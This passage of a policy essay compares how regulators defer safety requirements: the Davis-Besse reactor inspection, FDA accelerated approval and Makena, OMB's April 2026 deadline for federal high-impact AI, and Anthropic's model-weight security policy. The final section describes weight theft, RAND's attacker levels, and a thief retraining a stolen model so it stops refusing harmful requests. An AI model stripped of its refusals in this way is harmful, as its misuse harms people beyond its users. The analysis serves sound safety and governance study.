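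This approach handles combinations of failures much better than CMMC's points do. If a second fault raised the increase in risk from 60 to 600 in a million per year, the permitted time would drop from 30 days to about six, less a deduction for the risk the plant had already accumulated.

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of the increase. For diesel generators, engineers have decades of records on how often the generators fail and how often plants lose grid power. They also know that the generator is broken. Without that knowledge, they would have little reason to trust the result.

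### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC had to decide whether the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio could defer an inspection. The plant had a pressurised water reactor, in which water containing boric acid cools the fuel. Vertical tubes passed through the reactor vessel's steel lid, called the head. Tubes at another plant of this type had cracked. If water leaked through such cracks, the acid in it could eat into the head.

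The NRC asked the operators of Davis-Besse and similar plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December 2001, or to explain why the plants were safe without an inspection. CBS News reported that Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection that autumn. The inspection required a shutdown, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down the reactor for refuelling.

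GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes what followed. NRC staff initially decided that the plant did not meet several safety factors and drafted an order to shut it down. FirstEnergy supplied evidence that the reactor could keep running safely, and the NRC produced its own estimate of the risk. The two sides then compromised on a mid-February shutdown. According to an NRC inspection report, the plant shut down on 16 February 2002, 47 days after the original date.

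On 7 March, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head. Acid had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure, had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water. In a broadcast by Ideastream Public Media (2002), Jan Strassma, an NRC spokesman, said the emergency systems could have kept the reactor cool, although it would have been "a significant challenge". David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, replied that an NRC report had found that those systems would not work in 82 per cent of US plants. GAO was closer to the NRC on this point, saying the core would probably have melted if the backup systems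 had also failed. The plant stayed shut for two years.

The 47 days probably account for only a small part of the danger, because the corrosion had developed over several years. The larger failure was that nobody had looked for it properly in that time. NRC inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid deposits on the head and in clogged air monitors, but did not recognise them as signs of corrosion. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout, so it inspected the plant less. An inspection in December would have spared the public seven more weeks of risk, but it would almost certainly have found a cavity of much the same size.

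GAO concluded that the process behind the decision to allow the delay lacked credibility. It could not judge whether the decision itself was reasonable, because the NRC had recorded so little of its reasoning. The NRC took more than a year to provide a rationale. It had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance on licence changes, which it didn't always follow.

GAO found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepts. The NRC had not analysed the uncertainty in the estimate. GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, believed the uncertainty would have been so large that the estimate was of questionable value.

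The NRC's own inspector general had concluded, less charitably, in December 2002 that the agency allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also thought the agency had in effect required proof of danger before it would close a plant, when it should have required the operator to give reasonable assurance of safety.

NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft was not a balanced account of the agency's actions, and rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The agency's position in 2001 had some merit, since no US plant had found damage of this kind and the company's evidence suggested that the head was sound. But the company stood to benefit from the delay. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC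 to keep the plant running past the deadline.

Even with honest evidence, the NRC would have faced a hard calculation. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that the head was badly damaged, and that a badly damaged head would raise the rate of core damage by 1 in 100 per year. The expected increase is then 100 in a million per year, and 47 days of operation add about 13 in a million, which is 13 times the threshold for a repair time. If the chance of bad damage was only 1 in 10,000, the same delay adds about 0.13 in a million and looks acceptable. The decision depends almost entirely on how likely it was that the head was badly damaged, and the best way to learn that was to do the inspection. An AI developer that postpones a capability evaluation has the same difficulty.

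Davis-Besse's technical specifications also included a hard gate. They allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, which includes the head and its tubes, and required the plant to shut down within hours of finding any. By deferring the inspection, FirstEnergy and the NRC also delayed finding out whether the plant was already violating this rule, much as Spanair's crew took off without testing the alarm again.

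A stricter rule would treat an overdue inspection as a failed one, so a plant would have to shut down on the due date unless the operator had finished the inspection. But operators with sound reactors would lose weeks of output, and some would have to shut down twice in one winter. That loss seems reasonable for a reactor lid, because the inspection takes only weeks and the possible damage is catastrophic. The rule would be harder to defend for an inspection that could at worst reveal a broken gauge.

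## Drugs approved before their final trials

Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets some companies sell a drug for years before they finish the trial that would show whether it helps patients. That is a much longer delay than the 47 days by which the NRC let Davis-Besse postpone an inspection. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, partly in response to the HIV epidemic (Domike, Raju and colleagues, 2024, *Expediting treatments in the 21st century*).

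### What a company must show before sale

A company normally has to show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, or that it changes a measurement already proven to predict such a benefit. Under accelerated approval, the company can use a surrogate endpoint that is only "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit. For cancer drugs, this is often tumour shrinkage, which doctors can see on a scan long before they know whether patients live longer. The company can also use an early clinical result, such as the length of a pregnancy.

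A drug must still meet demanding requirements before approval. According to the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) (CDER is the agency's drug centre), the disease must be serious and the drug must generally offer an advantage over existing treatments. The company also needs substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate, and the FDA must be satisfied that the drug is safe. Only the confirmatory trial, which tests for the real benefit, can wait until after approval.

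In practice, some knowledge about safety also comes later, because the early trials are small. Among 133 cancer approvals covered by *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, the median trial had 130 patients. Even if all 130 took the drug, a side effect that affects one patient in 500 would have a 77 per cent chance of not appearing.

Accelerated approval doesn't lapse, unlike a conditional approval under CMMC. The company and the FDA agree on a completion date for the trial, but if the company misses it, the drug stays on sale until the FDA withdraws the approval or the company gives it up. In that respect, accelerated approval is closer to a federal agency's POA&M than to a defence contractor's.

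### How the deferred trials fared

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department checked how many companies were keeping to their planned trial dates. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers all 278 applications that the FDA's drug centre approved this way from 1992 to 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those (34 per cent) had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

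The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with late trials. Some of those drugs may well work, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted. But spending averaged about $250 million per drug per year, which gives a company little reason to quickly finish a trial that could end those sales.

The 34 per cent figure is hard to interpret because many of the other 69 applications had trials that were not due yet. In mid-2022, the FDA counted 108 unconfirmed products, of which 73 were less than three years past approval. The inspector general's figure also excludes trials that finished late.

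A better test is to wait until every drug's final trials have had time to finish. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, did this for cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, so each had at least five years. They counted 46 approvals, each for one drug in one type of cancer. The table combines their figures with those in a release from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024).

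| Of 46 approvals | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trial showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
| Trial did not show either | 19 | 41% |
| No result yet | 7 | 15% |
| FDA granted regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Approval withdrawn | 10 | 22% |

The FDA gave regular approval to 29 drugs, but only 20 had shown a benefit to patients, so at least nine received it without the evidence that their companies had deferred. The FDA can accept another surrogate endpoint at this stage, and Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval in a wider group relied on one.

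Some of the 19 drugs that failed to show a benefit may still have helped patients. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a difference in survival, and some patients would value a delay in tumour growth even if they did not live longer. OncLive, a cancer news site, notes that the study may also have overestimated the benefit, because the researchers had to use other published data for the seven drugs with unfinished trials.

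AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that, across drugs approved from 2013 to 2017, the time taken to withdraw those without a benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 had been on sale for at most about seven years when the study appeared, so it could not have taken 9.9 years to withdraw.

The newer count covers 133 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 and includes only settled cases. Of these, 102 (77 per cent) became regular approvals and 31 were withdrawn. Leaving out unfinished cases raises the share of regular approvals, which is the same problem as judging CMMC only by the contractors that reached a final status. Liu and colleagues' share was 63 per cent, but it would have been 74 per cent without their seven unfinished cases.

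### Makena

The FDA approved Makena, a weekly hormone injection, in February 2011 for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The evidence came from one trial of 463 women, in which 37 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent on placebo. Longer pregnancy was a surrogate for healthier babies, the outcome parents and doctors wanted. The FDA left it to a larger confirmatory trial to test whether the drug improved babies' health.

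In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that the surrogate, birth before 37 weeks, was not an adequate stand-in for harm to the baby, and the agency twice declined to approve the drug. It approved the drug after new research showed that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks do worse than full-term babies. That research didn't show that prolonging the pregnancy with a drug would help them. FDA staff later pointed out that an early birth might be a response to something toxic in the womb, in which case delaying it could do harm.

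Makena may also have looked effective because the women on placebo did unusually badly. Researchers had expected about 37 per cent of untreated women to give birth early, which was the rate among the women who took the drug.

The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, and its results came out in March 2019.

| Outcome | Original trial (drug / placebo) | Confirmatory trial (drug / placebo) |
|---|---|---|
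| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% / 55% | 23% / 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% / 31% | 11% / 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% / 20% | 5% / 5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 11.9% / 17.2% | 5.4% / 5.2% |

Makena had no visible effect on the babies or even on the surrogate endpoint. The difference in complications in the original trial was not statistically significant. The drug's known risks include blood clots and depression, so the FDA's drug centre concluded that taking it was riskier than taking nothing.

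### Why withdrawal took four years

The FDA didn't remove Makena until April 2023. Its drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, 19 months after the trial results. The manufacturer, since acquired by the drug company Covis, asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it, a period that included disputes over documents and the selection of a new panel of advisers. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) gives most of these dates.

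About half of the delay in withdrawing Makena was procedural, and the FDA could have avoided some of the rest by acting sooner. But because patients were already using the drug, Covis had arguments that no company has before its drug is on sale. Makena was the only approved treatment, medical societies recommended it, and patients testified that it had helped them. Covis warned that pharmacies would mix their own, less safe versions if Makena were withdrawn. It also argued that withdrawal would hurt Black women most, since they have a higher rate of premature birth.

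The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial. One of them, Dr Ellenberg, answered the argument about unmet need with "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." That seems right to me, but it leaves open whether Makena worked. Another adviser abstained on that question because nobody had shown that the drug was ineffective either.

By letting sales begin, the FDA had also slowed the trial and given the company a reason to dispute its result. The company began the trial in 2009, and most of the 391 American participants joined before February 2011. After that, few American women would risk getting a placebo when a doctor could prescribe the drug. The company turned to Russia and Ukraine, which supplied 61 per cent of the participants, and the trial ran until 2018. Covis then argued that its participants faced lower risks than the Americans in the original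 trial, so the result didn't settle whether Makena worked.

Covis offered to run another trial while Makena stayed on sale. FDA staff expected the trial to take at least ten more years and to meet the same resistance. The patient representative on the panel agreed, saying that if the drug was on the market she "would find a way to get it".

After the hearing, Covis agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for 21 weeks to wind down, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA instead ended the approval immediately. According to Fortune (2023), the agency had never before forced a drug approved on early data off the market, because other companies had withdrawn theirs voluntarily once it made its intentions clear. Covis had told the hearing that doctors' use of Makena had already fallen by 45 per cent since the trial's publication.

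### The 2022 reform

In 2022, Senator Ron Wyden complained that some companies were falling behind on their trials while the FDA "shied away from using its authority" (Michigan Public, 2022). Congress changed the law that December, too late to apply to Makena. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It can set enrolment targets and milestones, and companies must report progress about every 180 days. If a company doesn't pursue its trial diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure, with a meeting and a written appeal instead of the kind of hearing Covis had.

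The requirement makes part of a remediation plan a condition of approval. The company can still deliver the trial's results later, but it has to start the trial first. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) lists three conditions for a trial to count as under way: a realistic completion date, enough progress to expect the company to meet that date, and at least some enrolled patients. The FDA generally intends to withhold approval until a company meets these conditions, but it may make exceptions for some rare diseases or where a trial has to wait for an outbreak.

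Makena would probably have passed this test, since its trial had been enrolling for over a year at approval. Companies had also already started the confirmatory trial for 100 of the 133 settled cancer approvals, so a rule that only requires a start would have changed nothing for those drugs. The more useful part of the guidance lets the FDA require full enrolment before approval when it expects patients to stop volunteering afterwards. That requirement would have dealt with Makena's main problem but delayed its approval.

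There is little evidence so far of the reform's effect. The FDA continues to withdraw approvals when trials fail. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a withdrawal on 30 September 2026, after a trial failed to show longer survival. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, lists others in April and June, including two uses of the cancer drug Tazverik withdrawn after a safety problem emerged in the confirmatory trial. But withdrawals began to increase before the new law. HHS OIG found that half of all withdrawals up to its 2022 review had happened since January 2021.

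Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found from FDA records that many studies due after approval were still behind schedule or overdue. The investigation also covers medical devices and safety studies, so its findings aren't specific to accelerated approval. The FDA puts the median time to confirm a cancer drug's benefit at about three years, so many drugs approved under the new law have only recently reached the point where a delay would show.

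### When the bargain is reasonable

Three years is a long time for someone with a fatal cancer, and many early approvals turned out to be justified. By the FDA's count, 140 of the 282 products approved this way by mid-2022 had a confirmed benefit. One was the leukaemia drug Iclusig, whose manufacturer suspended sales over safety concerns. The FDA let it return with extra precautions, and the confirmatory trial then verified its benefit, so a stricter regulator might have kept a useful drug off the market.

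The lung cancer drug Iressa is a more ambiguous case. It failed its confirmatory trials and the company withdrew it. Later research showed that it helped patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, and the FDA approved it again for them. Early access had helped some of these patients years sooner, but it had also exposed many others to a drug that did little for them.

A rough way to weigh the two groups is to say that early approval is worthwhile if:

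Chance the drug works × years of access gained × yearly benefit > chance it fails × years on sale × yearly harm

Suppose half of the drugs approved early work and reach patients three years sooner, while the failures stay on sale for 12 years, as Makena did. If equal numbers of people take each drug, early approval does more good than harm only if the yearly benefit of a good drug is more than four times the yearly harm of a bad one. If the FDA removed failures after four years, the benefit would only need to be about a third larger than the harm. Faster withdrawal lets the FDA take more chances on early approval.

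Cancer drugs often meet even the higher standard, because an untreated patient may have only months to live. The case for Makena was weaker, because 78 per cent of women on placebo in its confirmatory trial reached 37 weeks of pregnancy. Most users therefore risked side effects to prevent a preterm birth they wouldn't have had without the drug.

The harm from a failed drug is also limited mainly to patients who chose the treatment and whose doctors can stop it, whereas a dangerous AI model released before testing could hurt people who never used it. Makena was a partial exception, because the babies had no choice and researchers still don't know whether the drug affects their long-term health.

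Until the confirmatory trial is finished, the surrogate endpoint is the only evidence patients have that the drug benefits them. The FDA doesn't seem to be generally reckless in judging surrogates. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) identified concerns in 3 of the 24 approvals it examined. When a surrogate is doubtful, though, most of the evidence has to come from the confirmatory trial, and the FDA would do better to insist that the trial be fully enrolled before the drug is first sold.

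## The April 2026 deadline for AI used by US agencies

US government agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for their riskiest uses of AI. An agency that missed the deadline was supposed to switch the system off without waiting for an order, whereas a drug with accelerated approval stays on sale until someone withdraws it. However, each agency judged for itself whether it had met the deadline and whether a system counted as risky.

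The deadline comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum also known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that also sets management rules for other agencies, issued it on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to comply. The safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI inside national security systems.

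### Which uses count as high-impact

AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. That includes effects on someone's privacy, health, job, housing or access to government services.

OMB also lists 15 categories that it presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency official can overturn the presumption for a particular use by explaining in writing why that use does not meet the definition. The explanation goes to the agency's chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency must appoint.

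The phrase "principal basis" is open to dispute. If an AI system flags suspicious loans and an employee reviews each flag, the agency can argue that the employee's judgement is the real basis for the decision. Under OMB's text, a use can be high-impact with or without human review, so the review alone does not settle the matter. But the 15 categories cover only AI that serves as a principal basis, so the agency can also argue that the presumption never applied to its system.

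### The seven practices

An agency has to do seven things for each high-impact use:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world. An agency that can't see the underlying model can send it queries and study the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. An employee who did not help to develop the system reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
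3. Monitor the system for errors and harmful effects, with periodic human review.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The memorandum requires agencies to complete the first two practices before deploying a new system. For systems already in use, the 365 days amounted to a deferral, and OMB required no compensating measures in the meantime. After that, agencies must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. The memorandum has no procedure for extending the deadline.

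The deadline has two exceptions. One exempts a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt out when possible and apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum length or number of people for a pilot, so a long one could resemble ordinary use.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a specific system. This requires a written finding that the practice would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A waiver has no end date, but the officer has to recertify it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

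### The extensions of 2024

OMB's previous memorandum on AI, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), did allow extensions. It required similar practices by 1 December 2024 for AI that affected rights or safety, but an agency could ask OMB for up to one more year for a particular use. The agency had to explain why it couldn't comply, describe what it was doing to reduce the risk, and submit a plan for meeting every requirement. OMB ruled out a second extension.

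The deferral was well designed on paper, with a remediation plan, some compensating measures, approval from outside the agency and a fixed end. But 206 of the 227 AI uses (91 per cent) that agencies had identified as affecting rights or safety by mid-December 2024 received an extension, according to a federal reference page, *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that the practices agencies most often asked to defer included independent evaluations and steps to reduce emerging risks.

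Most of these systems already had some safeguards. *AI in Action*, published by the government's Chief Information Officers Council, reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of the uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 per cent. Only 21 of the 227 uses had no extension, so at least 160 of the extended ones had an impact assessment. Many extensions therefore probably covered a few missing practices, which would be a more reasonable use of deferral than the 91 per cent figure suggests.

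OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 and started a new 365-day period for every agency. As a result, nobody learned whether agencies would have met the extended deadlines, the last of which was 1 December 2025. The change in effect renewed every extension, although OMB had refused to renew any individually. An agency with a full one-year extension gained another four months without having to ask.

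### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports how agencies responded in April 2026. The news site contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their inventories, the public lists of AI uses that agencies must update every year.

The best evidence that the deadline mattered comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of all reported high-impact uses. It filled in the nine safety fields in its inventory for 90 deployed uses, including systems that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and moved four others from "deployed" back to "pre-deployment" or "retired". The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements, but didn't say how many. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses,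 which had been in a pilot, but its inventory had no information about appeals for the other two.

A NASA spokesperson said the agency's only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement. Under the memorandum, each agency should have stopped the system or waived the missing practices. Instead, both agencies seem to have given themselves a deferral with no published end date.

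Other uses no longer had to meet the seven practices because agencies reclassified them as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and EPA did it for a records management system.

The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not respond. Homeland Security and Justice matter most because they account for 169 of the government's 445 high-impact uses. Homeland Security's include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents had used since May 2025 to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, which may explain the missing update, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said it had known the deadline for a year. The department may also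 have completed the practices without publishing anything.

FedScoop found almost no waivers. In the one it described, the Department of Energy's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool didn't need a waiver because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

### Which practices were unfinished

Agencies had appeals in place less often than any other practice. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's combined data, counts the answers for all 445 high-impact uses. For each practice, about 317 entries have no answer, mostly because OMB requires answers only for fully deployed systems. The table covers the entries that do have answers.

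| Practice | Established | In progress | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 |
| Public feedback | 47 | 81 | 0 |

Agencies had an appeal process for 16 of 128 uses, or 17 per cent if the 34 "not applicable" answers are left out. For the other practices, the share was between 29 and 37 per cent. Appeals also lagged in December 2024, when agencies had them for nearly half of the uses that affected rights. They may be slow to set up because an agency needs staff to hear them and a way to tell people that AI was involved. Without an appeal, a person wrongly flagged by the system may have no remedy while the agency finishes the other safeguards.

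The 82 uses with testing "in progress" are more worrying than the number of missing appeals. Agencies have to answer the testing question only for deployed systems, so many of these were probably in use before testing was finished. Some answers may date from before 3 April, when agencies were still allowed to use existing systems that they hadn't finished testing. Government Executive (2026) reports that OMB last updated the combined file on 14 April, before some agencies had revised their inventories.

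Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. This figure may overstate how many systems lacked a safeguard, since an agency may have done the work without recording it. It could also understate the number, since an agency can fill in a field by writing "in progress".

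### Why reclassification is hard to see

An agency could leave the regime by completing the practices, stopping the AI use, reclassifying it or using a waiver, though hardly any agencies declared one.

| Way out | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the practices | The agency, with a reviewer from its own staff | Nine safety answers, if the system is deployed |
| Stop the use | The agency | A "retired" label in the next inventory |
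| Reclassify the use | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer | A different label, without the safety answers |
| Waive a practice | The chief AI officer | A summary with the reasons |

An official who can't implement a required practice in time has good reason to prefer reclassification to a waiver. Reclassification removes all seven requirements, doesn't need the chief AI officer's approval and attracts less attention. OMB made reclassification easier in 2025. Under the 2024 memorandum, only the chief AI officer could decide that a presumed use was exempt, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. The main text of the 2025 version requires the officer to provide these decisions only if OMB asks, although a table at the end lists them among the items agencies report.

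The memorandum does tell agencies to publish a summary of each such decision and each waiver. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives a procedure and a deadline only for waivers. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had asked agencies to report both decisions and waivers.

Finding a reclassified use therefore requires comparing two versions of an inventory. Many entries lack a stable identification number, and Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 of the more than 3,600 uses listed in 2025 to entries from 2024. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Another eight matched uses gained a risk label in 2025. The 32 that lost theirs include nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, some of which sort threats for FBI field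 offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Agencies kept the label in about 85 per cent of the cases that Brookings could trace, so reclassification was uncommon. Some reclassifications are also easy to defend, such as that of Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant whose output mostly isn't used to decide anything about anyone's rights. But the combined 2025 inventory has another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, or one for every four that kept the label, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

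Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would leave less room for argument, but it would also cover many trivial uses, such as a summary an official skims before a meeting. Agencies would have even more to finish by the deadline.

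In August 2026, by contrast, the government's personnel office told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, although hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). The office reasoned that officials who independently review the data and the AI's logic provide their own justification for the decision. It wanted to reassure agencies that it considered too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that an AI recommendation about a candidate is likely to strongly affect who gets the job.

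The personnel office's argument works only if the official reviews the evidence independently. A recruiter with 500 applications and an AI ranking may read only the top 20, in which case the AI has effectively rejected the other 480. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) makes a similar objection to Homeland Security's reliance on human review. An agency could test whether its staff review cases independently by measuring how often they overrule the AI and how long they spend on each case.

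### What auditors and critics found later

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The agency's inventory also omitted a pilot it was running with the data company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot was a high-impact use, but the agency's managers disagreed. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a better process for identifying such uses.

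A second inspector general found that the IRS kept inconsistent records of how it checked data quality in its high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). This problem is less serious because the IRS had at least recognised that the models were high-impact.

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, about three months late. FedScoop found that the department had changed a few uses from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". The border agency gave no justification for changing one of them, a mobile identity tool for travellers.

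Outside reviewers disagree about how open DHS has been. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the January inventory. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS has not met even the administration's minimal standards. GAO's February review came before the April deadline, so it could not show whether DHS had met that deadline. An inventory can also include every required entry but contain little about how well a system works.

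In October the department adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the officer can waive even the directive's list of prohibited uses. A prohibition that one official can waive is much weaker than a hard gate, especially if that official must also promote the technology, as chief AI officers must under OMB's memorandum.

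The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs took four of its 94 deployed high-impact uses out of service and published safety information about the rest, and at least two other departments reported stopping something. They did this without the threat of a fine, and they might have done less if OMB had offered another round of extensions. But nobody outside the agencies had to confirm that a practice was complete or that a label was correct. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system cannot sue under it.

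Checking the labels would take much less work than checking the safeguards. A small team at OMB or GAO could read the written justifications for all 110 exempted uses in a few weeks. This would miss systems that aren't in the inventories, such as the Palantir pilot, but the team could look for those in federal contract records.

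## Protecting model weights from theft at Anthropic

Anthropic wrote its own rule on protecting model weights, unlike federal agencies, which had to follow a rule written by OMB. In 2023 the company promised to pause development of its models if it couldn't secure them well enough. It has since revised the policy eight times, and most of that promise is now a set of recommendations and public goals.

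### Why a developer can't undo a theft

Someone who steals model weights has a working copy of the model and can make more. The developer's filters and account bans have no effect on the copy, because they run on the developer's computers. The thief can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Fixing the security gap afterwards protects the developer's next model but not the stolen one.

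Even a short delay in fixing a security gap can therefore do lasting harm. Suppose a company with a certain gap has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in any one year. If it defers the repair for 180 days, as a defence contractor may, the chance of a theft before the repair is about 5 per cent. The FDA could prevent further harm from Makena by withdrawing the drug, but a developer that closes its gap on day 180 can't undo a theft that happened on day 30, and may not even know about it.

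If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a stolen copy will still be able to do so years later. A competitor that stole the weights would gain a fairly short lead, though, because a stolen model loses some of its value as newer ones overtake it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

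### Which attackers security has to stop

No company can keep out every attacker, so a security requirement needs to specify which attackers it covers. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). At each level, a company should be able to stop most attacks by a certain kind of attacker.

| RAND level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources |
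|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

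RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A hard gate at level 5 would therefore have effectively banned the models it covered. Some people would welcome a ban on the most dangerous models, but a regulator that wants one should say so openly.

### The original promise and the 2025 exception

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that matched levels of capability with the safeguards they required. GovAI explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. ASL-3 required security that made attackers without state backing unlikely to steal the model weights and kept states from stealing them without significant expense.

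Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained the company's promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but replaced many of the specific controls with a general standard. It also allowed equally strong interim measures when the full safeguards weren't ready.

At the same time, Anthropic described the controls it planned for ASL-3 but did not commit to them. Employees would need someone else's approval to access the weights, and that access would be temporary. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders. Some of these controls deal directly with disloyal employees, so Anthropic took that threat seriously in 2024.

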